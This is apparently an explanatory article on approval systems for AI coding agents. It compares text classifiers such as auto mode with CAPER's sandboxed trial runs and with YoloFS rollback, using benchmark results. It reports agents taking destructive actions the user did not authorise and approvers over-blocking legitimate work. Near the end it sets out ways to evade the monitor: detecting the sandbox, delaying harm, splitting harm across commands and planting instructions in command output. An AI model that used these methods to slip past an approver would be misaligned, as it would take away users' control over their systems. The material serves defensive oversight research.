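| CARE | 15.0 | 69.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| TS-Guard | 18.8 | 94.1 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6 | 62.7 | 14.7 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0 | 67.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Auto mode | 14.8 | 62.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| CAPER | 6.7 | 7.8 | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The last two columns empirically test the proof from hidden state. An approver that receives the same input in both workspaces should block both tools equally often, and all five text approvers blocked them at almost equal rates. CAPER blocked the dangerous tool 84 times as often as the harmless one.

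Stricter text approval could increase harm. In YoloFS-Ext, TS-Guard blocked 38.9% of the commands the agent proposed but only 8.8% of the dangerous tools. More tasks ended in harm than with no approver, probably because TS-Guard stopped the agent from reading the tools before running them.

CAPER's advantage on SABER is too large to be chance, although each system attempted each task only once. The 95% interval for the harm rate is 5.0% to 9.1% for CAPER and 12.2% to 18.0% for auto mode. Wu and colleagues corrected SABER's scoring after finding that it counted some harmless commands, such as script syntax checks, as harmful. CAPER's advantage was already present under the original scoring, with a harm rate of 9.0% compared with 16.0% for auto mode.

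CAPER's effect on legitimate work is less clear. It blocked at least one command in 78.8% of SABER tasks, and the share of tasks that the agent completed safely fell from 57.4% without approval to 48.6% with it. The agent more often declined a task or stopped to ask, which was sometimes the right response. SABER doesn't include harmless versions of its tasks, so these figures don't show how many of the blocks were unnecessary. The 1.0% false-block rate covers only the command that runs the tool in YoloFS-Ext.

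### What the approver needs to know

Wu and colleagues then varied the approver's input on YoloFS-Ext to find out which parts mattered.

| Input to the same approver model | Dangerous tasks harmed, % | Harmless twins blocked, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Command only | 44.1 | 52.0 |
| Whole conversation | 17.6 | 61.8 |
| Whole conversation and predicted effects | 3.9 | 61.8 |
| Whole conversation and observed effects (CAPER) | 7.8 | 1.0 |
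| Command and observed effects | 1.0 | 0.0 |

More conversation reduced harm and increased false refusals. The conversation isn't pure text in the proof's sense, because it can include the tool's code if the agent opened the file first. That may be why harm fell by more than false refusals rose.

To predict effects, a model read the command and followed the files it referred to, up to three levels deep, without running anything. This prevented about as much harm as observing the effects did. But the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins, including every one whose tool was a compiled program that the model could not read. It also blocked 46.2% of the twins that used a plain, readable script, while with observed effects it blocked none of those. The script contained all the information, so the obstacle was the model's uncertainty about its own reading.

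The approver did best when it saw only the command and its observed effects. YoloFS-Ext is easy for such an approver because the hidden harm is always that the command destroys a file unrelated to the request. In ordinary work, the user may have asked for the deletion, and an approver that cannot see the conversation could not know that.

In another test, leaving the changed lines out of the report raised harm from 7.8% to 13.7%, mostly because an overwritten file then appeared only as a file of a different size. In a test with a weaker approver model, the report cut false refusals from 53.9% to 4.9% but raised harm from 25.5% to 33.3%, so the report doesn't make up for an approver that misreads it.

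### Auto mode and its two kinds of error

Auto mode matters more than the other text approvers because many developers use it. Anthropic introduced it in March as a research preview (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan have started in auto mode since version 2.1.283.

Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons longer about whatever the first flagged. Anthropic tested them on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own staff and on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

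| | Ordinary calls blocked, % | Overeager actions missed, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First stage alone | 8.5 | 6.6 |
| Both stages | 0.4 | 17 |

The second stage makes auto mode tolerable to use but more than doubles the number of misses. The 17% miss rate is based on roughly nine misses among 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not asked it to overwrite the branch's history. Reporting the command's effects would not prevent this error, since the effect is already clear from the command. Observing effects helps when the text conceals the harm, but avoiding errors about consent requires a better judge or a question to the user.

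The results from Wu and colleagues fit this division. They also ran CAPER inside Claude Code in place of the built-in classifier, with the same agent and approver models. On SABER, 10.0% of tasks then ended in harm, compared with 14.8% under auto mode. On YoloFS-Ext, where the text conceals all the harm, the rate was 6.9% with CAPER and 62.7% with auto mode. For this comparison they replaced Anthropic's classifier model with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the figures measure auto mode's design, not the product Anthropic ships.

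Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the consent problem in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests, such as one to cancel the user's stale job for a certain ticket, and set them in environments where similar jobs belonged to other people or tickets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 changes in auto mode, of which 142 were to things the user had not authorised it to change. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through (81.0%).

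Auto mode never reviewed 51 of the 115 because they were edits to files inside the project. That part of the result is largely due to the test environment, which kept its lists of jobs and stored files in project files, so the agent could "cancel" a job by editing a list. Few real clusters work that way. But the classifier also did badly on the changes it reviewed, allowing 64 of 91 unsafe ones (70.3%) and blocking 22 of 69 safe ones (31.9%).

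Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, which happens less often in ordinary work. Part of the difficulty is again hidden state, since whose job a command cancels depends on the cluster's records, and the classifier does not receive the tool output in which the agent read them.

Anthropic has since added some state to the classifier's input, in the form of more context about the repository. It did so after hiring Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and the improvement held on attacks that Anthropic had never received.

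People may still do worse than the classifier. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But developers choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### Leaving the agent to undo its own changes

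YoloFS, a file system by Zhong and colleagues, also lets a command run before anyone judges it. They began with 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 52 of these, a filter had checked a command's text and missed its effect. In 41, a sandbox had blocked legitimate work or failed to protect the files inside it.

YoloFS redirects every write to a separate staging area, so the real files don't change until the user commits the writes. After each command, it takes a snapshot and lists the changed files for the agent, which can return to an earlier snapshot. Reads can disclose secrets, which nobody can undo, so when a command opens a sensitive path, YoloFS pauses it and asks the user about that path.

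Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. The agent noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, including one where a setup script had replaced the project's configuration with default values, it took the changes to be expected. The changes were still in YoloFS's staging area, where the user could reject them. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code with YoloFS needed 0.4 user decisions per task, compared with 0.9 for ordinary Claude Code.

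Wu and colleagues found more failures on their larger set. The agent restored an earlier state in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only three of those ended in harm. It restored nothing in the other 36, and 33 of them ended in harm. Overall, 35.3% of the tasks ended in harm, about half the rate without approval but more than four times CAPER's. CAPER has a separate model examine the same file changes before the agent receives any result, whereas YoloFS relies on the agent to recognise its own mistake. Only 22.5% of the dangerous tasks ended with the work safely done under YoloFS, compared with 60.8% under CAPER.

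This comparison is somewhat unfair to YoloFS. Wu and colleagues reproduced the interface the agent uses but blocked nothing, and they scored the staged files before any user had reviewed them. A careful user could have rejected some of the 35.3%, though one who approved the final list without checking it would not have. One review at the end of a session is probably less tiring than dozens of prompts along the way.

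On SABER, YoloFS had a slightly higher harm rate than no approval, 21.2% against 19.7%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to credentials that a command had already sent, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

### What a trial run misses

Rolling back a trial undoes only the effects inside the container. If a command pushes code or deletes a cloud server, a trial with network access has the real effect, and a trial without it shows only that the command tried to connect. Wu and colleagues suggest sending the traffic to a recording proxy that returns placeholder answers, so that the approver at least receives the request, though not what the server would have done. Downloads from an approved package registry are easier to handle because the files land in the container and a rollback removes them.

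The report also describes only one run, and a tool may behave differently at another time, on another machine or with network access. This matters less inside the container, because CAPER also tries and evaluates every later run. It matters more for code that leaves the container, such as a script that is harmless in every trial but does damage when a colleague runs it.

Neither benchmark includes an attacker who knows how CAPER works. Such an attacker could write code that detects the sandbox, delay the harm, or divide it among several commands that each look innocent. The attacker could also plant text in file changes and command output, which the approver sees through the report and the conversation. CAPER instructs the approver to treat this material as evidence and never as instructions, but nobody has tested whether this works against a deliberate attack. Anthropic avoids much of this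 risk by withholding tool output from its classifier, which then lacks the evidence that CAPER's approver uses. An approver that needs to see the system's state must read material an attacker may have written. A fixed rule that checks only which files changed would be much harder to manipulate with planted text.

CAPER covers only shell commands and leaves the agent's file edits to the harness, so it would also let through the unreviewed edits that Ji and colleagues counted. If an edit plants harmful code, CAPER can detect the effects when a later command runs it, but CAPER never runs a trial of an edit that directly ruins a configuration file.

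The delay is acceptable for most work. A typical decision takes the approver 3.2 seconds, and the snapshot and tracing add about half a second to an allowed command. Wu and colleagues measured this on small projects, and larger ones may take longer to copy and scan. YoloFS suggests that the file-system part can scale. A workflow that included building the Linux kernel took only 3.5 seconds longer than normal, all of it spent committing more than 100,000 files at the end.

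### The trial run needs a sandbox

A trial run actually executes the command, so on an unprotected machine a planted test would read the developer's keys, send them away and alter the terminal's start-up script before the approver received any report. CAPER can safely run commands before judging them only because the container confines their writes and the network is off. Wu and colleagues list the container boundary, the approver and the rollback mechanism among the things they trust.

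CAPER therefore depends on isolation and adds judgement about harms that isolation permits. In one case Wu and colleagues describe, the user asks the agent to run a database migration, and the build target that performs it also deletes three tables. The database is a file in the workspace, so an ordinary sandbox would allow the write. Auto mode also allowed the command. CAPER's report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command because it had destroyed data without a backup. The agent then copied the database and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.
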